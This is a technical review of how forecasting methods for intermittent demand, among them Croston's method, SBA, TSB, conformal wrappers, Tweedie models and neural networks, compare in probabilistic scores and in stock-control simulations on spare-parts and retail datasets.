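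| Panel | Periods without demand | Coverage, all periods | Coverage, periods with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| M5 | 61% | 83% | 69% |
| Online shop (UCI) | 74% | 79% | 47% |
| Car parts | 80% | 83% | 59% |
| Royal Air Force | 92% | 82% | 2% |

On the air force parts, the intervals met their coverage target while missing almost every nonzero demand. This is not necessarily a fault. If a part sells in one month out of twelve, an interval containing only zero is a correct 80% interval, even though it misses every sale. But a planner can then learn almost nothing from the coverage figure about how much stock to hold.

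Exchangeability also fails if demand changes over time. When a part is going out of use, errors from its busier years make the bound too high, and when demand is growing, the bound is too low. If a customer restocks on a schedule, the bound may be right on average over the cycle but too high just after an order and too low when the next one is due.

The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all periods and does not extend to a selected group of them. Many planners reorder just after a demand, so a bound with correct average coverage can still have the wrong coverage when they order.

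### Adaptive conformal prediction

*CONTINA* (2025), a paper on traffic forecasting, traces the wrappers that adjust to changing conditions to a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. The method changes the working miss rate according to recent results. Let a be the target miss rate, 0.1 for the 0.9 quantile, and aₜ the working rate in period t. In each period:

1. Calculate the bound from past errors as before, but at level 1 − aₜ instead of 1 − a.
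2. Observe demand, and set missₜ to 1 if it exceeded the bound and to 0 otherwise.
3. Update the working rate: aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ (a − missₜ)

Bai and Chu used a step size γ of 0.05. A miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next bound is at the 94.5% level. Each period without a miss raises the rate by 0.005, so nine of them cancel one miss, and the rate has no net change when one period in ten is a miss.

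The guarantee does not require exchangeability. For any sequence of demands, the average miss rate over T periods differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

which is 19/T for these settings. Over twelve months this is more than 1, so the guarantee is empty. Bringing the miss rate to within five percentage points of the target takes 380 periods, about a year of daily data or 32 years of monthly data.

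The guarantee also requires that aₜ can fall below zero, where the bound becomes infinite. Manokhin found that the Python package MAPIE keeps aₜ between 0 and 1. On three drifting series with a 10% target, MAPIE missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes, while the theorem's limit was 10.6%.

On intermittent demand, a miss at a high quantile can happen only in a period with demand, so the adaptive rule raises the bound just after a demand and lowers it gradually afterwards. Exponential smoothing moves its forecast in the same way, a problem Croston set out to correct. On the air force parts, Bai and Chu found that making ADIDA's wrapper adaptive increased its pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile from 0.489 to 0.560. Losses at the three lowest levels fell, so the average over all five barely changed.

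### Five wrapped methods on five panels

Bai and Chu's main score is the average pinball loss over the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles, scaled so that series of different volumes can be combined. The table gives each method's results when forecasting the whole test period from a single starting date. TweedieGP is a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) with a Tweedie distribution, which allows both exact zeros and large orders. EBB is Bai and Chu's own method.

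| Method | Royal Air Force | Automotive | Car parts | Online shop | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston, wrapped | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.401 | 1.550 | 1.690 |
| SBA, wrapped | 0.329 | 0.326 | 0.398 | 1.549 | 1.694 |
| TSB, wrapped | 0.381 | 0.346 | 0.378 | 1.174 | 1.879 |
| ADIDA, wrapped | 0.310 | 0.328 | 0.357 | 1.124 | 1.715 |
| IMAPA, wrapped | 0.312 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 1.128 | 1.719 |
| TweedieGP | 0.276 | 0.298 | 0.321 | 0.884 | 1.623 |
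| EBB | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.323 | 0.885 | 1.671 |
| Always zero | 0.267 | 0.561 | 0.374 | 0.916 | 1.959 |

EBB combines a demand probability with a log-normal distribution of demand sizes, and moves each item's estimates towards those of other items. Without this adjustment, its demand probability is essentially the same as TSB's. The adjustment helped most when records were short. With six months of history, removing it raised the loss by 5% on the automotive parts and 12% on the air force parts. With the full history, removing it raised the loss by about 1% on each.

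TweedieGP and EBB had lower losses than all five wrapped methods on every panel. But the size of the gap, and sometimes even its direction, depends on the quantile level. The air force parts show this most clearly:

| Quantile level | Five wrapped methods | TweedieGP | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five levels | 0.310–0.381 | 0.276 | 0.267 |
| 0.9 | 0.491–0.499 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
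| 0.95 | 0.488–0.506 | 0.462 | 0.507 |
| 0.975 | 0.537–0.601 | 0.352 | 0.520 |
| 0.99 | 0.526–0.564 | 0.247 | 0.529 |

Because 92% of months have no demand, zero is the right forecast for most parts at all five levels in the main score. The wrapped methods do worse there mainly because they forecast small positive amounts. At the 0.9 level, they are within 2% of one another and all do better than TweedieGP. At 0.99, which matters for critical spares, their losses are more than twice TweedieGP's. Bai and Chu write that the all-zero forecast does worse than every method with a positive forecast from 0.95 upwards, but in their results it beats all five wrapped methods at 0.975.

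They attribute the wrappers' poor results at these levels to scarce calibration data. This seems unlikely, since they pooled the errors of all the series in a panel, and 14 months of errors from 5,000 parts come to about 70,000. The pooling is a more plausible cause. It adds the same margin to every part's forecast, and that margin is far too large for a part that sells in ones and too small for a part that sells in hundreds.

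TSB's results also reflect its settings. Bai and Chu ran it with smoothing constants of 0.5 for sizes and 0.45 for the demand probability, well above the 0.05 to 0.2 that Syntetos and colleagues consider realistic. Tuning the constants lowered the RMSSE of TSB's point forecasts on the automotive parts by 5%, but the wrapped results use the untuned version.

The choice of wrapper can matter more than the choice of forecaster. In a second test, where the methods received new demand data every week or month, making ADIDA's wrapper adaptive cut its loss on the online shop data from 1.158 to 0.911. This reduction of 0.247 is larger than the 0.219 gap between the best and worst of the five methods with the ordinary wrapper. About 70% of the reduction came from the 0.9 quantile, where the ordinary wrapper had done worse than forecasting zero. Even with the adaptive wrapper, ADIDA's average loss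 was less than 1% below that of the all-zero forecast.

The adaptive wrapper did not help every forecaster equally:

| Online shop data, updated weekly | Without adaptive wrapper | With adaptive wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| ADIDA | 1.158 | 0.911 |
| TSB | 1.373 | 0.943 |
| EBB | 0.854 | 0.908 |

TSB's loss was 19% higher than ADIDA's with the ordinary wrapper but only 3.5% higher with the adaptive one. EBB produces its own distribution, so it needs no wrapper, and adding one made it worse. EBB's own distribution had a 26% lower loss than ADIDA with the ordinary wrapper. When both methods used the adaptive wrapper, their losses differed by 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. On M5, however, the adaptive wrapper improved EBB by 7%.

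DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the series in a panel, had the lowest loss on the online shop data (0.820) and M5 (1.263) in this second test, but it did worse than EBB on the automotive and air force parts. It also produces its own distribution, so its lead over the wrapped methods may not come from better estimates of demand.

### Taking the distribution from another model

A planner can also combine a point forecast with another model's distribution. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for health sites in Côte d'Ivoire, where local planners produce point forecasts. The planners may know that a product is about to be discontinued, or that past stockouts make the recorded demand too low. US aid officials told the researchers that they cared most about the intervals' upper limits because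 they wanted to avoid running out.

Constrained quantile regression averaging combines the available forecasts using weights chosen separately at each quantile level to minimize pinball loss on past data. The constraints keep the quantiles consistent with one another. If an expert forecasts 6 units and a statistical model's 0.9 quantile is 10, a weight of one quarter on the expert and three quarters on the model gives a combined 0.9 quantile of 9.

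SBA's forecast could take the expert's place. The spread of the combined distribution would still come mainly from the other model, so a good CRPS would be weak evidence for SBA. Comparing the combination with the other model alone would show whether SBA's forecast added anything.

### A test that would isolate the forecaster

Bai and Chu's results are rankings of forecaster and wrapper pairs. To compare the forecasters themselves, a researcher could combine each one with every wrapper, using the same calibration periods and tuning effort, and compare forecasters only within a wrapper. If ADIDA beat TSB with every wrapper, the advantage would come from ADIDA's forecasts. If the order changed from one wrapper to another, neither would be better in general. The forecasters should include the plain average of past demand, since it has often matched the Croston family.

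A method with its own distribution, such as TweedieGP, needs two entries. One would score its full distribution. The other would keep only its mean and put that through the same wrapper as SBA's forecast. Comparing the two wrapped forecasts would show which method estimates mean demand better for this purpose. The difference between TweedieGP's two entries would show how much its own distribution improves on the wrapper's. The wrapper should scale errors to each item's volume, and the results should list each quantile level separately, including those above 0.9.

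## How do methods that forecast the whole distribution perform?

A method that produces its own distribution needs no plug-in or wrapper, so researchers can score its output directly. Some of these methods keep Croston's split between whether demand occurs and how large it is, while others forecast total demand in one step:

| Design | Croston's split? | Distribution of demand in a period |
|---|---|---|
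| Willemain–Smart–Schwarz bootstrap | Yes | Past sizes, drawn at random and slightly altered |
| Hurdle shifted Poisson | Yes | Demand probability, with sizes of 1 plus a Poisson variable |
| Negative binomial with a smoothed mean | No | Negative binomial |
| iETS | Yes | Demand probability, with log-normal sizes |
| Deep renewal process | Yes | Negative binomial intervals and sizes |
| TweedieGP | No | Tweedie |
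| TWEES | Partly | Tweedie, with separate smoothing of mean demand and demand probability |
| Fixed distribution | Optional | The history itself, or a standard distribution fitted to it |

### The bootstrap

A bootstrap simulates future demand by drawing at random from past demand. Willemain, Smart and Schwarz published the best-known version for intermittent demand in 2004. Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015), in *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands*, set out its steps:

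1. Estimate from the history how often a demand follows a period with demand, and how often one follows an empty period.
2. Starting from the latest period, use these two probabilities to simulate which periods of the lead time have demand.
3. For each of those periods, draw a size X from the past demand sizes.
4. "Jitter" the size by drawing Z from a standard normal distribution and replacing X with 1 + INT(X + Z√X), where INT drops the fraction. If the result is zero or less, keep X.
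5. Add up the demand over the lead time, and repeat many times to build a distribution of the total.

In the spare part's record, a demand followed half of the empty months but never followed another demand. After the demand in month 12, the bootstrap therefore always simulates an empty month 13 and at most one order in months 13 to 15. The 0.9 quantile of the three-month total is 6 units, compared with 8 if the months are independent. The lower figure would be right for a customer who restocks at intervals, but it is based on only three months in the record that came after a demand. If demand were equally likely in every month, all three would still have been empty 30% of the time.

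Jittering can produce simulated orders larger than any in the record, but it makes them too large on average, because step 4 in effect rounds up. If every past order was for one unit, the simulated orders average 1.68 units.

Zhou and Viswanathan proposed a bootstrap that draws whole inter-demand intervals from the history instead of using the two probabilities. In their 2011 test on real data, simpler methods were more accurate. Zhou and Viswanathan attributed this to short demand records.

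Syntetos and colleagues asked whether bootstrapping is worth its complexity. They compared it with exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA, each with a plug-in negative binomial distribution. They tested the methods on a year of weekly demand for 4,076 items of costume jewellery and four years of monthly demand for 3,055 electronics spare parts. They used each method to set order-up-to levels for four service targets, from 85% to 99% of replenishment cycles without a shortage.

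On the jewellery, which had a one-week lead time and mostly sold in ones and twos, the bootstrap gave slightly better service at the higher targets. With $175,000 invested in stock, it avoided shortages in about one percentage point more of the cycles than the other methods. On the electronics parts, exponential smoothing gave service about one percentage point higher than the bootstrap with €40 million invested, although Syntetos and colleagues had thought the bootstrap might do better with these parts' three-month lead time and many outliers. With €35 million invested, backorders were €1.4 million under exponential smoothing and €2.2 million under the bootstrap. The bootstrap gave better service only at high levels of investment, by about half a percentage point at €65 million.

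They concluded that the added complexity was questionable. They tested the published algorithm, but Smart Software, which holds the patent, says its commercial version differs in several important ways.

### Count models

Snyder and colleagues use distributions of whole numbers and let the mean change over time. Their simplest dynamic model is a Poisson distribution whose mean is the exponential smoothing forecast, and another uses a negative binomial distribution in the same way. Their hurdle shifted Poisson model keeps Croston's split and updates the demand probability in every period, as TSB does. They choose the smoothing constant and the other parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded demand most probable.

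They compared these models on monthly demand for parts from a US car maker, using 45 months to fit the models and six to test them. Their version of Croston's method smooths sizes and intervals as usual, but adds a geometric distribution for the intervals and a shifted Poisson distribution for the sizes. The table shows improvements over a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean. Each figure is 100 times the difference in the logarithm of the score, so small figures are close to percentage improvements. The distribution score is the version of CRPS for whole numbers.

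| Model | Distribution score, one month | Distribution score, six-month total | MASE, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hurdle shifted Poisson | 9.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Fixed negative binomial | 13.7 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Smoothed Poisson | 18.4 | 38.2 | 19.4 |
| Smoothed hurdle shifted Poisson | 22.7 | 37.1 | 15.8 |
| Smoothed negative binomial | 26.9 | 44.2 | 18.9 |
| Croston with added distributions | 18.5 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
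| Always zero | 10.0 | −2.8 | 68.4 |

The fixed models all forecast the same mean, so they have the same MASE. The negative binomial therefore does better than the Poisson on the distribution scores entirely because of its shape.

The smoothed hurdle shifted Poisson and the adapted Croston method assume the same type of size distribution, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of their update rules. Updating every month did better than updating only when a demand occurred, particularly for the six-month total.

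The choice of parts probably favoured smoothing. Of 2,509 complete series, Snyder and colleagues kept the 1,046 that had demand in at least ten months, including some near the start and end of the record. This removed the slowest-moving parts, for which they think a fixed model may be preferable. Even among the parts they kept, a fixed model scored best on an information criterion for 60%. But using the smoothed negative binomial for every part gave better forecasts than choosing a model for each one.

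### iETS

iETS is the multiplicative model described earlier, which Svetunkov and Boylan published in *iETS* (2023). In the original version, order sizes follow a log-normal distribution. The demand probability can be constant, or it can change through smoothed intervals, as in Croston's method, or through direct smoothing, as in TSB.

In their 2017 working paper, Svetunkov and Boylan compared these versions with two of the count models on the automotive and Royal Air Force parts. The table gives the average log score over the test period, with the sign set so that lower is better:

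| Model | Automotive | Royal Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| iETS, constant probability | 6.95 | 5.95 |
| iETS, smoothed intervals | 7.29 | 6.38 |
| iETS, smoothed probability | 7.00 | 5.95 |
| Smoothed negative binomial | 11.30 | 6.16 |
| Smoothed hurdle shifted Poisson | 14.49 | 10.28 |

These are the versions of iETS that round sizes up to whole numbers. The unrounded versions scored better still, even on simulated whole-number demand, but this is probably an artefact. The log score of a continuous distribution uses a probability density, which can be far above 1 if past orders were nearly all the same size. The probability of a whole number cannot exceed 1, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. Svetunkov and Boylan dropped the series with infinite scores, about 7% of the automotive parts and 13% of the air force parts.

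Letting the demand probability change over time did not improve the average score on either collection. But when Svetunkov and Boylan ranked eleven models on each air force part, smoothing the probability did significantly better than keeping it constant (average ranks of 3.66 and 4.53 for the unrounded versions). In simulations with 12 to 84 periods of history, the constant probability gave the best distribution scores even when the true probability was changing, and smoothing the probability did best only with 988 periods. Smoothing the intervals was never best, even on demand simulated from that model.

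This is weak evidence against Croston's method itself, because the interval version's squared error on the air force parts was 10% higher than that of the ordinary Croston forecast. Svetunkov and Boylan attribute the difference to how they estimated the parameters.

### Deep renewal processes

In a renewal process, the waiting time for the next event starts afresh after each event. Croston's model, which assumes independent geometric intervals between demands, is the simplest example. Türkmen and colleagues kept this framework but replaced exponential smoothing with a small recurrent neural network. After each demand, the network reads the latest interval and size, updates an internal state of ten numbers, and uses that state to set the distributions of the next interval and size. A single network learns from all the series in a data set.

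The other change is to replace the memoryless geometric distribution of intervals with a negative binomial. The chance of a demand can then rise as time passes since the last one, as when a customer restocks periodically, or fall, as when demands come in clusters. But the negative binomial can't fit very regular intervals. If they average three months, it requires a variance of at least 2, compared with 6 for the geometric. The spare part's intervals of 3, 4, 2 and 3 months have a variance of only 0.5.

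Together, these changes produced the network's large lead over the Croston-style models. A version that used the exact time of each online shop order did slightly better at the median (a loss of 8.23 against 8.40) but slightly worse at the 0.9 quantile (4.50 against 4.30). Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series*, extended the tests to the automotive, air force and Walmart data. They describe their results on real data as mixed, and most promising on the Walmart sales.

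### Tweedie models

The Tweedie distribution treats demand in a period as the total of a random number of orders, each of a random size. The number of orders follows a Poisson distribution, so it can be zero, and the sizes follow a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. The variance depends on the mean μ:

variance = φ μ^ρ

Here φ sets the overall spread, and ρ, between 1 and 2, sets how quickly the variance grows with the mean.

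TweedieGP, which had lower average losses than all five wrapped methods in Bai and Chu's test, models the mean with a Gaussian process. Damato and colleagues introduced a simpler alternative called TWEES in 2026. It smooths mean demand and the demand probability π separately, then chooses φ so that the chance of zero demand equals 1 − π. With this choice of φ, the variance is

μ² / [ (2 − ρ) × (−ln(1 − π)) ]

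TWEES keeps ρ between 1.2 and 1.8. For the spare part, with a mean of 1.17 and a demand probability of one third, this range implies a variance of at least 4.2, but the recorded variance was 3.14. A Tweedie distribution suits items with occasional very large orders better than items like this one, whose orders are all of similar size.

### A benchmark of eleven methods

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues used their R package fable.intermittent to compare TWEES with ten older methods. Two of these use fixed distributions, which ignore the order of past demands. The first, the empirical distribution, gives each demand level a probability equal to the share of past periods in which it occurred. The second is a fitted distribution, chosen from five standard ones with an information criterion.

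The benchmark covers the automotive and air force parts, daily sales of 118 pasta products, and 280 of the daily Walmart series. For each series, the methods forecast two successive test windows of six months, twelve months or 28 days, depending on the data set. The table gives the RMSSE of the mean forecast and the scaled pinball loss at two quantile levels for nine of the eleven methods, leaving out two Bayesian count models.

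| Method | Walmart, RMSSE | Walmart, 0.75 | Walmart, 0.995 | Air force, RMSSE | Air force, 0.75 | Air force, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEES | 0.830 | 0.651 | 0.084 | 0.702 | 0.474 | 0.221 |
| Smoothed negative binomial | 0.835 | 0.651 | 0.101 | 0.704 | 0.474 | 0.215 |
| Smoothed hurdle shifted Poisson | 0.837 | 0.644 | 0.116 | 0.703 | 0.475 | 0.241 |
| Empirical distribution | 0.899 | 0.769 | 0.078 | 0.703 | 0.474 | 0.234 |
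| Fitted fixed distribution | 0.899 | 0.768 | 0.079 | 0.703 | 0.474 | 0.221 |
| Willemain–Smart–Schwarz bootstrap | 0.907 | 0.740 | 0.082 | 0.722 | 0.475 | 0.209 |
| Zhou–Viswanathan bootstrap | 0.904 | 0.701 | 0.071 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.364 |
| Markov Walk (normal) | 0.854 | 0.806 | 0.207 | 0.703 | 0.798 | 0.309 |
| Non-negative ARMA (normal) | 0.844 | 0.776 | 0.200 | 0.715 | 0.805 | 0.309 |

On the air force parts, the fixed distributions were within 0.001 of the lowest RMSSE and tied for the lowest loss at the 0.75 quantile. They also had the lowest RMSSE on the automotive parts, where the methods had only 12 or 18 months of history. Records that short contain too little evidence to distinguish a real change in demand from chance.

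With a short record, however, the empirical distribution does poorly at high quantiles, because its 0.995 quantile is then the largest past demand. On the automotive parts, its loss at that quantile was 0.100, about twice the fitted distribution's 0.052. The standard distributions extend beyond the largest past demand, which helps if their tails have roughly the right shape.

On the Walmart series, which are over five years long, the smoothing models had clearly lower RMSSE than the fixed distributions. But at the 0.995 quantile, the Zhou–Viswanathan bootstrap ranked first and the empirical distribution second, although both were among the worst on RMSSE. Years of daily sales contain enough large orders to estimate a high quantile directly.

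The last two methods in the table show the opposite pattern. Both assume a normal distribution and replace negative quantiles with zero. On the air force parts, the Markov Walk model's RMSSE was almost as low as TWEES's, but its loss at the 0.75 quantile was 68% higher. A researcher who compared only the means would have rated these two models about equally good. A normal distribution's median equals its mean and its 0.75 quantile is higher, so both quantiles are positive even for a part with no demand in nine months out of ten, for which zero is usually the correct forecast.

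The hurdle shifted Poisson had the lowest loss of all eleven methods at the 0.975 quantile on the air force parts but the highest on the automotive parts. Damato and colleagues attribute its weakness at high quantiles to the Poisson distribution's short tail and to the few demands available for estimating sizes. On the pasta sales, the smoothed negative binomial and TWEES had the two lowest RMSSEs and the two lowest losses at the 0.975 quantile.

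### Separate models or one shared model

All eleven methods fit a separate model to each series. In another 2026 study, Damato and colleagues compared such local models with global ones, which learn one set of parameters from all the series in a data set. They used more than 40,000 series from the Walmart, online shop, automotive, car parts and air force collections.

TiDE, a fairly small neural network, was the best global model overall. It usually had lower losses than the local models at the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles, while TweedieGP remained competitive at 0.99. Sharing information across series did not always help. On the air force parts, the quantiles of each part's own history gave the best results at the 0.8 and 0.9 levels and the lowest RMSSE.

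The larger models, Autoformer (a transformer) and a version of LightGBM that forecasts distributions, performed no better than the smaller ones. They were slow to train, and their accuracy varied widely over ten training runs. LightGBM's success with point forecasts in the M5 competition therefore did not extend to distributions here.

Damato and colleagues also tested TiDE with different output distributions. Replacing the negative binomial with a Tweedie distribution lowered the scaled loss at the 0.99 quantile on all five data sets, by 0.13 on the Walmart sales and 0.97 on the online shop data. The loss at the median changed by at most 0.02. With the same network and training data, the choice of distribution mainly affected accuracy in the tail, where planners of critical parts need it.

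### How close these tests come to the Croston family

None of these studies tests the five methods' own distributions, because they have none. The nearest equivalents are:

| Method | Closest test of a distribution | Distribution added |
|---|---|---|
| Croston | Car parts, Snyder and colleagues | Geometric intervals, shifted Poisson sizes |
| Croston | Car parts and online shop sales, Türkmen and colleagues | Geometric intervals, Poisson sizes |
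| Croston and SBA | Jewellery and electronics, Syntetos and colleagues | Negative binomial |
| TSB | iETS with a smoothed probability, Svetunkov and Boylan | Log-normal sizes |
| ADIDA and IMAPA | None | None |

A poor score in the first two rows could come from Croston's updates or from the Poisson distribution's short tail. The iETS version of TSB fits its parameters differently, so its score does not apply to TSB as planners use it.

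Svetunkov and Boylan scored the point forecasts of Croston's method, SBA and TSB, and their errors were close to those of the distribution models. On the air force parts, their scaled squared errors were between 10.61 and 10.63, compared with 10.54 for the best version of iETS. On the automotive parts, TSB had the lowest squared error of all the methods. A better estimate of the mean may therefore account for little of the value of models that forecast distributions. Fixed distributions suggest the same, since the mean of the empirical distribution is the simple average of past demand, which has often been about as accurate as the Croston family in tests of point forecasts.

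The stock test by Syntetos and colleagues gave exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA the same type of distribution, so it compares their forecasts more fairly. The three performed similarly on the jewellery. On the electronics parts, exponential smoothing gave the best service at most levels of investment, and Croston's method gave better service than SBA. Syntetos and colleagues attribute Croston's advantage over SBA to its upward bias, which increases both stock and service. All the methods fell well short of the 95% and 99% targets on these parts. Exponential smoothing reached only 95% when the target was 99%.

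## Can a stock simulation compare the methods instead?

A stock test like the one on jewellery and electronics parts needs no probabilistic score. It has four steps:

1. Each method forecasts mean demand per period from the same history.
2. One stock rule converts every forecast into an order-up-to level.
3. The simulation replays later demand period by period, filling orders from stock and ordering replenishments.
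4. The researcher compares how much demand each method's stock served and how much inventory it needed.

A stock simulation works for any method, and planners care directly about both results. But when a method gives only a point forecast, the stock rule has to supply the rest of the demand distribution.

### The distribution inside the stock rule

A common rule for the order-up-to level S is

S = μ̂ (L + R) + K σ̂ √(L + R)

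where μ̂ is the forecast of mean demand per period, σ̂ is an estimate of its standard deviation, L is the lead time and R is the time between reviews. The safety factor K is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at the target service level, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. The rule therefore adds a plug-in normal distribution to every forecast.

With a lead time of two months, a monthly review, a σ̂ of 1.77 and a 90% target, the second term, which is the safety margin, is 3.9 units for the spare part under all three methods. The level is 6.9 units with SBA, 7.3 with Croston's method and 8.0 with TSB. The safety margin therefore makes up more than half of SBA's level.

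If the normal distribution fits badly, a wrong forecast can give better service than a correct one. The item that sells ten units in one month out of ten has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. At an 80% target and the same lead time, the correct mean gives a stock level of 7.4 units, which is never enough to fill an order for ten. A forecast of 1.9, almost twice the true mean, raises the level to 10, which is enough to fill some orders.

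The rule also sets levels too low because researchers measure service only when customers order. A level of 8 has a 93% probability of covering three months of demand for the spare part. To fill an order, however, the stock must cover that order plus any demand in the two months before it. In a month with an order, the probability of this is only 82%, and the planner would need a level of 10 to raise it above 90%.

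Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, found this shortfall for every method they tested on the 5,000 Royal Air Force parts, using a normal distribution and targets of 90% and above. Croston's method and its variants came closer to the targets than exponential smoothing and moving averages did. The Levén–Segerstedt method came closest, although its forecasts are more than twice the true mean for a part that sells in one month out of ten.

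Teunter and Duncan then changed the rule, replacing one month's mean demand with the forecast demand size, because each lead time starts with a demand. Service with Croston's method and SBA rose close to the targets, and exceeded those above about 94%. The improvement came from the stock rule, since the forecasts had not changed.

### A benchmark of 38 methods

The largest recent test is *Accuracy Is Not Service*, by Joo Ern Chin, Shih-Fen Cheng and Aldy Gunawan. They studied a logistics operator whose spare-parts contract measures performance by complete orders. If a customer orders five different parts and one is missing, the whole order counts as a failure.

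Chin and colleagues trained 38 methods on 69 months of demand and replayed 20,330 real orders for 3,828 parts. Every method used the rule above, with a lead time of six months, a monthly review and an 80% target. The table gives results for eight of the methods. WMA is a weighted moving average, and Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai are foundation models.

| Method | Accuracy rank out of 38 | MASE | Orders filled completely | Inventory relative to naive |
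|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMA | 1 | 0.80 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 3 | 0.90 | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 1.04 | 54.4% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 1.15 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 1.51 | 79.3% | 1.22 |
| Moirai | 34 | 3.32 | 71.9% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 35 | 3.38 | 85.8% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 3.55 | 90.6% | 1.49 |

The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. Across all 38 methods, the correlation between the accuracy and service rankings was −0.555 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26), where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The correlation stayed negative at every target from 70% to 95%.

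The operator supplies parts for 41 fleets of equipment. Chin and colleagues set an illustrative goal of completely filling at least 80% of orders for at least 80% of the fleets. Only six methods met it, among them Croston's method, SBA and ADIDA, and they needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as much inventory as the naive method.

In most of the table, the methods that filled more orders also held more stock. Croston's method filled a share of orders 31 percentage points higher than TimesFM did, but held almost four times as much inventory. From these two results alone, a planner can't tell which forecast would serve customers better for the same money.

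A few pairs are more informative because one method filled more orders with less inventory. Chronos-Bolt filled slightly more orders than WMA with 44% less inventory. SBA filled 84.7% of orders with 1.36 times the naive method's inventory, while Moirai filled 71.9% with 1.38 times.

The accuracy ranking is also less certain than it looks. When Chin and colleagues ranked the methods within each of their 31 demand segments, simple exponential smoothing had the best average rank, but its lead over the 27 methods below it was not statistically significant. Methods designed for intermittent demand did best in some segments with level shifts and poorly in others.

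### Over-forecasts as hidden safety stock

Chin and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the direction of forecast bias. In a sample of 500 parts, they added up each method's forecasts over twelve months and subtracted actual demand:

| Method | Average excess of forecast over demand, units per part |
|---|---|
| Croston | +8.9 |
| ADIDA | +8.5 |
| SBA | +7.3 |
| TSB | +4.5 |
| Chronos-Bolt (tiny) | −7.1 |
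| TimesFM | −8.3 |

The stock rule multiplies the monthly forecast by seven, the number of months in the lead time plus the review period. The gap of 17.2 units a year between Croston's method and TimesFM therefore adds about ten units to the average part's order-up-to level, before any difference in σ̂, and these units act as extra safety stock.

They also note that 53% to 54% of the absolute error of Croston's method and SBA comes from months without demand, compared with about 26% for the naive forecast. This is weaker evidence of over-forecasting, because even an unbiased forecast has exactly half of its absolute error in those months if it is constant and smaller than every order. Its total error above demand must equal its total error below demand, and it is above demand only in months without demand.

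The known bias of Croston's method is at most 11% at α = 0.2, which is too small to explain an excess of 8.9 units. Demand averaged about 17.5 units a year across all the parts, so if the sample is typical, the forecasts were about 50% too high. SBA also had a large excess, even though it should forecast slightly too little. Falling demand is a likelier cause, as with the air force parts.

### How far the result depends on the test

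Chin and colleagues use a non-standard version of MASE. It divides the error in a forecast of total demand over six months by the error of a reference forecast, which repeats the average of the last three months of history. If the reference forecast is exactly right, the score is the undivided error in units.

This penalizes positive forecasts for slow-moving parts. An item that sells in one month out of ten has a 39% chance of nine empty months in a row, and the reference forecast of zero is then exactly right. If mean demand is 1 unit a month, a correct forecast scores 6 and a forecast of zero scores 0, while the best methods average below 1. A positive forecast also raises the stock level, so the measure itself contributes to the negative correlation.

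Using a reference based on one month or twelve barely changed the ranking, but adding up the errors of all parts before dividing put TimesFM and other foundation models first. Both versions use absolute error, which favours forecasts below the mean when demand is skewed. Ranking by squared error would be a better test of whether accurate forecasts of the mean lead to poor service.

The simulation measures service by complete orders, which is a demanding standard. If each of ten parts is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, an order for all ten is complete only 35% of the time. The simulation also rejects incomplete orders and keeps the available parts for later customers, whereas another operator might ship them.

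This standard did not cause the reversal, however. Chin and colleagues also scored each part separately by how often stock fully covered demand in the months that had any. The correlation was then −0.58.

A larger safety factor K can compensate for a method that forecasts too little. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimized its cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant (p = 0.09). With the factor that maximized each method's service, it was −0.38 and still significant.

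Even at the largest safety factor K tested, TimesFM and WMA filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too much reached 97% to 98%. Part of this gap may be due to σ̂ rather than the forecasts of the mean. Each method had its own σ̂, and if that is close to zero for a part, a larger K adds almost no stock. The result for Croston's method also depends on the σ̂ that the researchers added to it.

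**The data.** The per-part measure allows a comparison with public data, which contain no record of multi-item orders:

| Data | Correlation between accuracy and service ranks |
|---|---|
| Industrial spare parts | −0.58 |
| Royal Air Force, 500 parts | −0.17 |
| M5, 250 items by month | +0.36 |

On M5, only about 5% of the test months had no demand, and the more accurate methods gave better service. But the share of zeros does not explain the whole pattern, because the air force parts have more zeros than the industrial parts but a weaker correlation. Among industrial parts chosen to be as sparse as the air force parts, the correlation was still between −0.42 and −0.47. Bias direction does not fully explain the difference either, because the foundation models forecast too little and the Croston family too much on the air force parts too.

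### Croston's method against SBA

Syntetos and Boylan (2006), in *On the stock control performance of intermittent demand estimators*, simulated stock for the 3,000 automotive items and reported that SBA performed better than Croston's method, exponential smoothing and a moving average. Syntetos had described a similar simulation in 2001. It used a negative binomial demand distribution and the same way of estimating variance for every method, so differences in performance are more clearly due to the forecasts than they are in the 38-method benchmark.

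The table gives the average share of demand that each method met from stock, over lead times of one, three and five months and smoothing constants from 0.05 to 0.2:

| Method | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| Croston | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Moving average | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| SBA | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At the 90% target, every method gave more service than requested, and SBA came closest to the target with the least stock. Syntetos reasonably counts this in SBA's favour, since a firm that asks for 90% does not want to pay for 95%. At the 95% target, SBA fell slightly short.

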